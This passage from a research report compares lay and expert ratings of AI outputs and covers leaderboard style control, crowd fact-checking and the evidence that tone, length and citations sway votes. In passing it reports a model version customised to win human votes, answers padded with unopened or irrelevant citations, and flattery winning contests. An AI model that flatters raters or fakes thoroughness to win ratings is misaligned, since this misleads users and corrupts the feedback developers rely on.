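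But workers who saw both stories together gave ratings much closer to the teachers', which suggests that the others had mostly lacked a standard of comparison. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most workers rated only one or two. So the gap between teachers and workers reflects practice and care as well as training. The workers also weren't much cheaper, at $144 for rating 200 stories compared with $187.50 for the teachers.

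Seeing two texts together helps only if one is good enough to make the other's faults noticeable. In the study by Karpinska and colleagues, the better text was a story written by a human.

Untrained raters could not distinguish text written by GPT-3, the 2020 successor to GPT-2, from text written by people. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 workers five texts each, drawn from stories, local news and recipes. Workers correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written the text 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. They also agreed with one another barely more than chance would predict, so there was no common signal that a majority vote could have used.

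Identifying whether a person or a machine wrote a story doesn't measure its quality, since the machine's story could in principle be better. The workers' reasons are more informative. In a sample of 150 explanations, Clark and colleagues found nearly twice as many comments on form, such as spelling and style, as on content. Workers disagreed about whether a spelling mistake suggested a machine or a person. Brief training with worked examples shifted their attention towards content but raised their accuracy at identifying the author only to about 55%.

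GPT-2 and GPT-3 are far behind current models, so these numbers don't describe how people rate today's chatbots. But the finding still holds that untrained readers in a hurry judge mostly by form, which is the first thing language models got right.

### True and false news

A news headline offers no such clues about whether it is true, but *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the best results for lay raters. Facebook supplied 207 articles, mostly chosen because its systems had flagged them as possibly false or because they were spreading widely. Each of 1,128 American workers read the headline and opening of 20 articles and rated their accuracy on seven scales. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article in detail.

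The three fact-checkers often disagreed. They all put an article in the same category (such as true, false or misleading) only 49% of the time, and the average correlation between their accuracy scores was 0.62. Eight workers, split evenly between the political left and right, reached a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average when the workers could see who had published the article. With 22 workers, the correlation was 0.66, significantly above the fact-checkers' 0.62. MIT News put the cost at about 90 cents per story.

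However, the 0.62 and the 0.66 don't measure quite the same thing. The crowd's scores were compared with an average of three fact-checkers, and an average is easier to match than one noisy person. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agree with one another, that person's correlation with their average would be:

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72

By this fairer standard, 22 workers did almost as well as one fact-checker, which is impressive given that they had read only a headline and a sentence or two.

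The crowd was also most reliable when the professionals agreed. Given one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that they didn't, 26 workers scored the true one higher 86% of the time. This was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and below 80% for the rest.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, reached a much less favourable conclusion the same year. On each of 39 days, they sent the most popular new articles from outlets known for publishing false stories to about 90 American adults and a panel of fact-checkers. They judged the crowd's answers against the fact-checkers' most common answer. The following figures come from *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), a commentary by two of the study's authors. Simple votes by randomly chosen or politically balanced crowds were right less than 63% of the time. A single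 fact-checker agreed with the most common answer of the others 72.8% of the time. Restricting the crowd to people who knew a lot about politics raised its accuracy only to 64%, and machine learning applied to the crowd's answers reached 68% at best.

Allen's 86% and Godel's 63% are not directly comparable, because picking the truer of two articles is easier than putting a single article in the right category. But each crowd was also measured against professionals, and only Allen's came close to them. Sanderson and Tucker point to three differences between the studies:

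- Allen's articles came from both mainstream and low-quality outlets, and Godel's only from low-quality ones.
- Many of Allen's articles were months or years old, while Godel's raters answered within three days of publication, often before anyone had published a correction.
- Allen's raters saw a headline and opening, and Godel's saw the whole article.

The choice of outlets probably matters most. Sanderson and Tucker say that in their unpublished work, ordinary people judged mainstream stories much better than stories from low-quality outlets. Lay readers can use a well-known publisher's name as a cue without checking anything, and Allen's crowd did slightly better when it could see who published a story. That cue can't separate true stories from false ones when every story comes from a dubious outlet. The age of the articles may also have helped Allen's crowd, since some raters could have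 remembered how a story turned out. It is less clear why reading more should have hurt Godel's crowd, although a full article has more room than a headline to persuade readers of something false.

The disagreement has continued in reviews of the field. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) argue for the claim in their title, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*; three of the four also worked on the 2021 study. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, conclude that volunteers are valuable but can't replace professional fact-checkers. The two positions are compatible if crowds mainly sort stories and professionals judge the difficult ones. Godel and colleagues suggest a similar role for crowds, as one part of a larger fact-checking system.

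### Plays and learners' essays

*Wisdom or Madness?* (Mollick and Nanda, 2016) compared lay and expert taste in theatre, where the two seem likely to diverge. It used projects from Kickstarter, a website where the public can pledge money to creative projects. According to Roberto's *Experts vs. Crowds* (2014), the sample was 120 theatre projects that each asked for at least $10,000. Sixty had missed their target, 40 had just reached it and 20 had exceeded it. Thirty theatre experts then evaluated the proposals.

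The crowd and the experts agreed to a significant extent. When they disagreed, the crowd had usually funded a project that the experts would have turned down. Mollick and Nanda found no difference in how funded projects turned out between those that only the crowd had backed and those that the experts also liked.

At most 60 projects had outcomes to compare, so few that a real difference could easily go unnoticed, and none were projects the crowd had rejected. The backers also differed from paid raters in ways that should have helped them. They were spending their own money and chose which projects to look at, and many were the sort of people who would buy a ticket. Mollick and Nanda think crowds are particularly useful where they are the end users. For a play, the audience's enjoyment is a large part of success, so the crowd was partly predicting its own reaction.

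Crowds also seem able to judge essays by language learners. Thwaites, Vandeweerd and Paquot had crowd workers compare learners' texts in pairs. Ferrazzo cites work by Thwaites and colleagues among the evidence that crowd workers are a viable resource for judging language proficiency. The task suits lay raters because most native speakers can hear when a sentence is clumsy, and clumsy sentences are a large part of what an assessor of language skill wants to measure.

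### What the successful crowds could rely on

Crowds did best when raters had a way to judge the answer. Anyone who reads English can tell from a paragraph whether "president" means the head of a company. Allen's raters couldn't check a headline, but they could draw on what they knew about the publisher and the story. A worker who scores a translation without comparing it closely with the original has no such way to notice a mistranslation that reads well.

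Crowds also came closer to experts when both groups interpreted the question alike. Everybody understands "which event happened first?" in the same way, but "overall quality" leaves each rater to decide how to weigh content against style. Gillick and Liu's workers ranked the copied summaries first for overall quality but only fourth for content. The narrower question therefore brought them closer to the experts, although few of the differences in their content scores were large enough to be reliable.

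The importance of fluency changed as language systems improved. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, describe an analysis of summaries from a 2004 competition that found almost no correlation between how well a summary was written and how much of the original's meaning it covered. But a summary needed decent language to score well on coverage, so as long as many systems wrote broken sentences, a crowd that noticed only the writing could still pick out some of the worst work. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) similarly notes that the studies supporting crowd ratings of translation had used older systems, and that their findings might not hold for better ones.

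Raters can no longer rely on broken sentences as a warning, because language models now rarely write them. The purifier report would probably have read just as well if the agent had opened all fourteen links.

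## Lay and expert ratings of the same AI outputs

Researchers have had lay people and experts judge the same AI answers to find out what lay raters notice in fluent writing. The results range from fairly close agreement to opposite preferences. They vary partly because of the subject matter and partly because of the experts. In some studies the experts had no training in the subject, and in others they disagreed with one another nearly half the time.

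### Everyday chat

Arena's founders, Chiang and colleagues, made an early comparison of lay and expert ratings for their 2024 paper. They took 160 contests between GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, and Llama 2 13B, a much smaller model from Meta, and another set between GPT-4 Turbo and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Two experts chose the better answer in each contest without knowing which model wrote which. The experts checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes per contest.

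The labels "expert" and "lay" don't quite fit these groups. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who would have had no special knowledge of many of the subjects, and Arena's voters included many AI hobbyists and researchers. The main difference between the groups was probably that the experts had instructions to check the facts.

Voters and experts made the same choice 73% to 83% of the time. Chiang and colleagues considered this high and attributed the remaining disagreement mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But GPT-4 Turbo was so much better than its opponents that both groups usually chose it, so they would often agree even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. Against Llama 2, for example, it won 81% of contests with the voters and 89% with one of the experts, so unrelated choices would still match 0.81 × 0.89 + 0.19 × 0.11 = 74% of the time.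 The table compares the actual agreement with baselines calculated this way from unrounded win rates, ignoring ties.

| Who agreed | GPT-4 Turbo v Llama 2: actual | Baseline | GPT-4 Turbo v GPT-3.5: actual | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 73% | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 78% | 73% | 83% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 90% | 79% | 79% | 76% |

All the groups favoured GPT-4 Turbo overall. In the contests against Llama 2, the voters agreed with the experts about as often as the win rates alone would predict, while the experts agreed with each other considerably more often. In the contests against GPT-3.5, the voters did at least as well as the experts by this measure. The samples are small, so these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that Arena's votes were better evidence about which model was stronger than about which answer in a given pair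 was better. This matters for reward models because they learn from votes on particular answers.

In November 2025 LMArena launched Arena Expert, a ranking that uses only the hardest requests from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this ranking with the general one for 139 models. The scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Elo uses the same formula as Bradley-Terry, but one Bradley-Terry point equals about 174 Elo points.

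Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored almost the same in the general ranking, at 1460 and 1465. In the expert ranking they scored 1545 and 1440, a gap that implies Opus would win about 65% of the votes between them. LMArena attributes such differences to experts' higher standards, but the requests in the expert ranking are also different, and a hard request can expose faults that anybody would notice, such as a program that doesn't run. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points in the expert ranking, while other models lost 9. Harder requests could produce that pattern even if the same people had voted in both rankings.

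### Wrong answers that lay raters accepted

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted errors in answers to 40 questions that required no specialist knowledge, such as how to deal with stress. They had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each question. Some were correct, some had factual errors and some had spelling or grammar mistakes, with versions of each at about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji then checked the answers by hand and edited them where necessary.

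The major errors were often obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

In the main comparison, 377 workers on Mechanical Turk saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Twenty expert raters did the same for a sample of 200 pairs. The longer answers received these Elo scores:

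| Answers of about 100 words | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |

The crowd ranked these four kinds of answer in the right order, but the gaps between the scores were small. The scores imply that the crowd would prefer a correct answer to one with several major errors 59% of the time, and the experts would do so 83% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. By Condorcet's reasoning, a majority vote of many such workers could still be quite accurate if they did better than chance on most individual questions.

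The crowd did worse on the short answers. Wu and Aji also had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, the crowd gave short answers with several major errors a score of 955 and correct ones 963, which means the correct answer would win only slightly more than half the time. The experts' scores were 787 and 1040, which would give the correct answer a win about 81% of the time. So asking directly about accuracy was not enough to make the crowd notice the errors. Wu and Aji report in the 2025 conference version of their paper that separate questions did not significantly improve the crowd's ratings.

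Specialist knowledge can't explain this gap, because the questions did not require it and the experts did not need it to qualify, only a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The experts may have read more carefully, since they spent about two minutes on each pair, while the workers had to wait only 20 seconds before submitting a choice. The experts' scores are also less certain than the crowd's, because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons.

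In medicine, lay people judged advice that most of them had no training to check. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians marked each AI answer as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate. By their combined marks, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy.

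Shekar and colleagues recruited 300 lay participants for three experiments. In one, 96 people each read ten questions, each with an answer from a doctor or GPT-3, and judged whether each answer was valid without knowing its source. They accepted 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 81% of the doctors' answers. They said they would be about as likely to follow the low-accuracy AI advice as the doctors'.

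At approval rates of 95% for high-accuracy AI answers and 87% for low-accuracy ones, a majority vote would accept nearly all of both. A stricter threshold could in theory separate the two. But if every low-accuracy answer had the same 87% chance of approval from each rater, rejecting 95% of them with a 91% approval threshold would take roughly 200 independent raters.

The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it sounds because the doctors' answers were short website replies, some with typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than GPT-3's. The "low accuracy" group also included answers that were not plainly wrong, such as any that three physicians marked "maybe" and one marked "yes".

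The physicians' judgment was also open to bias. Three of the original four also rated the doctors' answers, knowing which answers came from AI, and gave the AI significantly lower marks for accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference on any of these measures. Lay people's average ratings, which were about as high for GPT-3 as for the doctors, were consistent with this result. Their more serious weakness was in telling GPT-3's better answers from its worse ones.

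Current models give far better medical answers than GPT-3, so a lay person who trusts one today will be right much more often. But a higher share of good answers doesn't make people better at spotting the bad ones. Shekar and colleagues tested only GPT-3, but they expect people to have the same trouble with newer models.

### Preferences in law and literature

Lay people also preferred AI advice to a lawyer's in a study that used a more recent model. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) collected two sets of answers to 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, one written by ChatGPT-4o and the other by three specialist lawyers. Lay participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each piece of advice.

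Fifty participants who did not know who had written the advice gave ChatGPT's advice an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' advice 6.74. A repeat with 78 new participants gave averages of 7.08 and 6.82. Participants who knew the source rated the two about equally. In a separate test, 110 people did only slightly better than chance at telling ChatGPT's advice from the lawyers'.

Schneiders and colleagues did not have anyone assess the advice for accuracy, so the lay participants' preference can't count as an error, and ChatGPT's advice may have been better. But one published example suggests that the choice could matter a lot. A homeowner said the council had refused permission for a metal fence and told them to build a plain timber one. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, whatever its colour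 or material, unless the property is listed or lies in a national park or conservation area. Someone who knows no planning law can't easily tell which answer to follow.

The style of the advice may have affected the ratings. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but they scored as harder to read on a readability formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complicated language for good advice.

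Researchers have directly compared lay and trained readers' judgments of literary writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 graduates of leading US creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

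The two groups preferred different writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which work out at the following shares of comparisons in which readers judged the AI passage better written:

| How the AI wrote the passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| After extra training on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

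Trained writers changed their minds about the AI's prose after the AI received extra training, which removed quirks such as a high density of clichés. Before that, they had been less likely to choose passages that detection software identified as AI writing, and Chakrabarty and colleagues traced part of this effect to clichés. General readers were no less likely to choose such passages. They favored the AI more after its extra training, but as a group they had already preferred it, so their majority verdict did not reveal the faults that trained writers saw.

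General readers were not mistaken if the aim was a passage that most people would enjoy, but the trained writers' judgment counts for more if the aim was to write as well as the best novelists. The general readers also did not share a single taste. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with one another was only 0.08 for the first kind of AI passage, compared with 0.41 among trained writers.

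### What each group looks for

People may judge the same answer differently because they have different ideas of what makes an answer good. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and lay users to write criteria for judging AI answers in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Each person wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised them after seeing an AI's answer.

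Experts mostly wrote criteria about facts, preventing misconceptions, and long-term benefit to the person receiving the advice. Lay users paid more attention to presentation and to whether they could use the answer straight away. Both priorities are reasonable for a diet plan, but a reader who looks mainly for one that is easy to follow may approve a plan that is bad for somebody with kidney disease.

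People's criteria also depended on when they wrote them. Experts often came up with theirs when they read the request. Once participants had seen an answer, the groups' criteria became more alike, because everyone wrote about features of that answer. A ventilation engineer might think of ozone before opening the purifier report, while a parent who starts from the report will probably think about its table, links and running costs. Szymanski and colleagues therefore suggest bringing experts in early to set the criteria.

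### How often experts agree with one another

Comparing ratings with an expert's assumes that another expert would have given much the same ratings. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal document or a financial spreadsheet, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared work by AI models with work by a human professional, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

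It's possible to estimate what this does to a lay rater's score. Suppose that one of two pieces of work really is better, that each expert independently picks it with probability *q*, and that there are no ties. Two experts then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

expert-expert agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 71% implies that *q* is about 82%. Even a lay rater who was never wrong would therefore agree with a single expert only 82% of the time, and the other 18% would count against the lay rater. For a rater who is right with probability *a*, the formula is:

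rater-expert agreement = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

GDPval had no lay raters, but OpenAI trained an AI grader for it that agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The formula gives the grader an accuracy of about 75%, compared with the experts' 82%, so the five-point gap in agreement corresponds to a gap of about seven points in accuracy. The same correction applies to lay raters. The less experts agree with one another, the more a given gap in agreement understates the gap in accuracy.

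Any mistake that the experts share also counts as accuracy in the formula, so a lay rater who avoids that mistake will look less accurate than the experts.

### When experts have different standards

Experts can also disagree when none of them has made a mistake. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied long AI-written reports that answered scientific questions, much like the purifier report but with academic sources. They hired five experts, nearly all in computer science, to rank three reports at a time by overall quality, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55% of the time.

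| Study | What experts compared | Time taken | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Two chatbot answers | 3 to 5 minutes | 79% and 90% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work by AI and people | Over an hour | 71% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Three scientific reports | 45 to 50 minutes | 55% |

These percentages are not quite comparable. Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement when one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner, and a more lenient count raised their agreement figure to 82.9%. Experts therefore chose opposite winners much less often than 55% suggests, but many still disagreed about whether two reports differed meaningfully.

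Hwang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the experts' priorities. The experts also rated reports on separate qualities, such as whether each paragraph was relevant, the report covered everything they expected and the citations supported its claims. One expert's overall rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's depended much more on the citations, so the two could rank reports differently even if they agreed about every fact in them.

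The formula for expert accuracy doesn't apply to this kind of disagreement, because no single report is the better one. A lay rater's measured accuracy depends on which expert the researcher hired. Averaging several experts' ratings makes the standard more stable, but it also sets the weight of each quality without anyone having chosen those weights.

Even so, expert disagreement can't explain every gap. Random differences between experts pull their average choice towards 50%, but not past it. Trained writers chose the first kind of AI passage 27% of the time, while general readers chose it 57% of the time. These figures fall on opposite sides of 50%, so the two groups did favour different writing. Wu and Aji planted the errors themselves, so their crowd's failure to notice bad advice about coffee doesn't depend on what the experts thought.

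Keeping only the cases on which experts agree can raise scores, but those cases are probably the easier ones. When Hwang and colleagues did this in testing an AI grader, its agreement with the experts' overall preferences rose from 51.6% to 62.4%. Allen's crowd of news readers likewise did best on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous. A lay crowd that scores well on such cases may do much worse on the disputed ones, which are often where a developer most needs help.

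Asking narrower questions lets a study keep more of the hard cases. In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues had the experts and the AI grader assess citations for the same set of claims, instead of letting each choose its own. The experts and the grader agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether a citation was relevant to it. In the purifier example, "does this page say that the device gives off ozone?" is a better test of lay raters than "is this a good report?", because two engineers would probably agree on the answer to the first question.

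Researchers also have to decide how much expertise the expert raters need. Hwang and colleagues compared experts who judged questions close to their field with experts who judged their own questions on topics they knew intimately. The AI grader matched the overall preferences of the first group 65% of the time and those of the second group 57% of the time. The groups made only 60 and 75 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. But the experts working on their own topics were also less inclined to defer to the grader when they reviewed cases where it had disagreed with them about relevance. A lay crowd might therefore look more accurate when compared with a general ventilation engineer than with one who has spent years measuring ozone in schools.

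Agreement also depends on how different the outputs are. When Hwang and colleagues looked only at three systems of clearly different quality, the experts agreed substantially more often. Chiang and colleagues used pairs that were just as easy to tell apart, comparing GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models. Their agreement rates of 73% to 83% are therefore a poor guide to how often a lay voter and an expert would agree about two leading models today.

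## How surface polish moves lay votes

A parent reading the purifier report can see that it has fourteen links, but can't easily tell whether the agent opened the linked pages. Raters in this position tend to judge what they can't check by visible features such as links, length, tidy headings and a confident tone.

These cues used to be fairly reliable because they took work to produce. Suppose that half of all reports are thorough, and that 80% of the thorough ones but only 20% of the careless ones have a long list of links. A report with such a list is then 80% likely to be thorough, so a parent who knows nothing about air quality can judge reports well by their links. Now suppose that software can easily add links to any report, so that 80% of careless reports have a long list too. A report with a long list is now only 50% likely to be thorough, the same as for any report, but a parent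 who hasn't noticed the change will still feel 80% sure.

Judging by surface cues can work very well when the cues correlate with quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used outputs of deliberately different quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Human raters preferred the better output only 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer one would have been far more accurate. But a language model can produce length and references without the research they used to require. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of AI answers tended to treat density and numerous references as signs of quality, even when the references weren't credible or relevant.

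### Arena's style control

The best-known method for measuring these effects comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 post by the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena. The method, called style control, adds features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

1. For each contest, count the length of both answers in tokens (words or pieces of words), and count their headings, bold phrases and lists.
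2. Turn each pair of counts into a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.
3. Rescale the differences so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical difference for that feature.
4. Find the model scores *s* and the feature weights *w* that together make the actual votes most probable.

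With *d* for the rescaled differences, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄))

Every model has its own score, so the weights depend largely on whether a model wins more often when its answer is relatively long or heavily formatted. The adjusted scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers matched in length and formatting.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. At that weight, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of otherwise even contests, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weights for formatting roughly doubled or tripled, because long answers usually have more formatting and the formatting weights then included some of the effect of length.

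The adjustment changed some models' ranks considerably:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

These models are long out of date, but Arena still uses the method. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found in July 2025 that the weights had stayed fairly stable over time. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects on answers from models that search the web, so in August 2025 the site went back to unadjusted scores as the default for that ranking.

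In April 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, calling this "sentiment control". A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. After the adjustment, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 rose, while xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell. Meta had customised that version to appeal to human voters, according to an LMArena statement that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) reproduced.

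Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users had made requests such as "roast me". For those users, a harsh tone was part of a good answer, so it would be wrong to subtract its effect as mere style.

### What the correction can take away

The same problem affects length. Suppose one agent usually compares five purifiers and another compares three. Parents prefer the first agent's reports because they cover more, but these reports are also longer. Coverage isn't a variable in the regression, so the regression attributes part of its value to length, and the first agent's score falls. LMSYS warned of this in the original post, noting that a step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better.

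In May 2026 Arena found that voters in one type of contest favoured the answer on the left, and corrected for this with the same regression method. This is safer than correcting for length or headings, because those can make an answer more useful and its position on the screen can't. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) acknowledges that controlling for features like length and headings changes what a study measures, and that one common way of doing so also removes any quality that correlates with them.

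The best recent test of style control uses Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (*What Wins a Vote?*, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes between pairs of answers in French. They adjusted for readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary as well as formatting and length. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The public leaderboard has its own style control. Switching it on in July 2026 moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

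To check whether adjustment brings a ranking closer to ability, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks that don't rely on human votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting correlated less well with all seven than the unadjusted ranking did. The broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covered 38 of the models. Its correlation was 0.72 with the unadjusted ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting and 0.64 with the fully adjusted ranking.

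None of those seven differences was statistically clear, and the index comparison didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. The benchmarks mostly test subjects like science, mathematics and programming, so they are a poor measure of whether a recipe or a letter is well written. Still, if style control mainly removed bias, the adjusted rankings should have moved closer to at least some of the benchmarks. Only the fully adjusted ranking did, and only on one benchmark with ten models. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings because the gap between them shows how much a model's position depends on presentation.

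Voters in their data may also rely less on surface cues when they have seen more of a conversation. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning in contests with a single question, but only 7% higher odds when the user had asked follow-up questions before voting. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ from the rest in other ways.

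A proper test would show different voters the same content with different presentation. That's easy enough with bold text but harder with length, because making an answer longer or shorter can change its content. *JudgmentBench* had this problem when it reversed the lengths of its paired outputs.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of AI answers. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to write assertively, as if it knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if it didn't. Crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and the authors checked a sample themselves.

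| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to the crowd | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowd reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious answers, but the true order of the three versions was the reverse. The cautious answers were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

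The authors checked only about 60 answers for each version, so their percentages are rough, and they knew what they were testing. The figures also exclude refusals, which were much more common when the model was cautious. But the authors found several times as many errors in the assertive answers as the crowd did, a gap too large for these problems to explain easily.

The workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which suggests that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. That is too little time to check many facts, so it isn't surprising that workers relied on tone.

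Hosking and colleagues also tested whether workers could judge accuracy separately from other qualities. They sometimes showed workers an answer that the same model had written to a different request, which made it irrelevant but no less factual. Workers still marked these answers as containing more factual errors, perhaps because a bad overall impression affected their judgment of the facts. This may help explain why Wu and Aji got so little improvement from asking their crowd about accuracy separately.

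Complicated language didn't have the same effect, as workers reported about the same rate of factual errors whether the model had used simple words or technical ones. But a different group of workers, who only rated overall quality, gave higher scores to assertive answers, with a correlation of 0.68 between quality and assertiveness ratings. Good answers may also sound more assertive, so this correlation doesn't show how much the tone itself raised the scores.

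Weaker evidence suggests that length affects whether people notice mistakes. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge AI answers to 15 reasoning problems. Seven answers had a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But the seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so each figure depends on only a few problems, and some problems may have been harder than others.

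### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations should be a better cue than tone, because readers can follow them to the source. Miroyan et al. analyzed about 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web, using the kind of regression used for style control. The weights were 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for answer length.

For about 800 conversations, Miroyan et al. had a language model open the cited pages and judge whether each one supported the claim next to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had almost the same weight, 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. If voters had been following the links, irrelevant citations should have counted for much less than supporting ones, and contradicting ones should have lost votes.

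These are correlations, and an answer with many loosely related citations may be better in other ways, for example because the model searched more widely. The "irrelevant" group also included citations for inferences that went slightly beyond the source, which some users wouldn't mind. Even so, the result fits the purifier report closely, since the parents would probably give it as much credit for its ten unopened links as for ten that the agent had read.

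Length mattered less when users only wanted a fact, with a weight of 0.156, so voters don't reward extra words regardless of the task.

### Substance and flattery in HUMAINE

The strongest evidence in favour of lay voters comes from *The State of HUMAINE*, a June 2026 report by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. People from the general population of the UK and US talked to two anonymous models about whatever they liked and then chose the better one. The study collected 50,769 votes with a clear winner, covering 51 models.

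Prolific distinguishes "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery, from "cheap wins", in which the less effective answer won while being wordier or more flattering. There were 2.49 taste wins for every cheap win (95% confidence interval 2.39 to 2.60), so the more effective answer won 71% of the contests in these two groups.

The report also gives odds ratios for individual features. An odds ratio of 1.28 means that a score one standard deviation higher than the rival's multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28. The pooled figures compare all contests together, while the adjusted figures account for differences in model strength. The last column converts the adjusted figures into a win rate.

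| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio | Win rate in an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Wordiness | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

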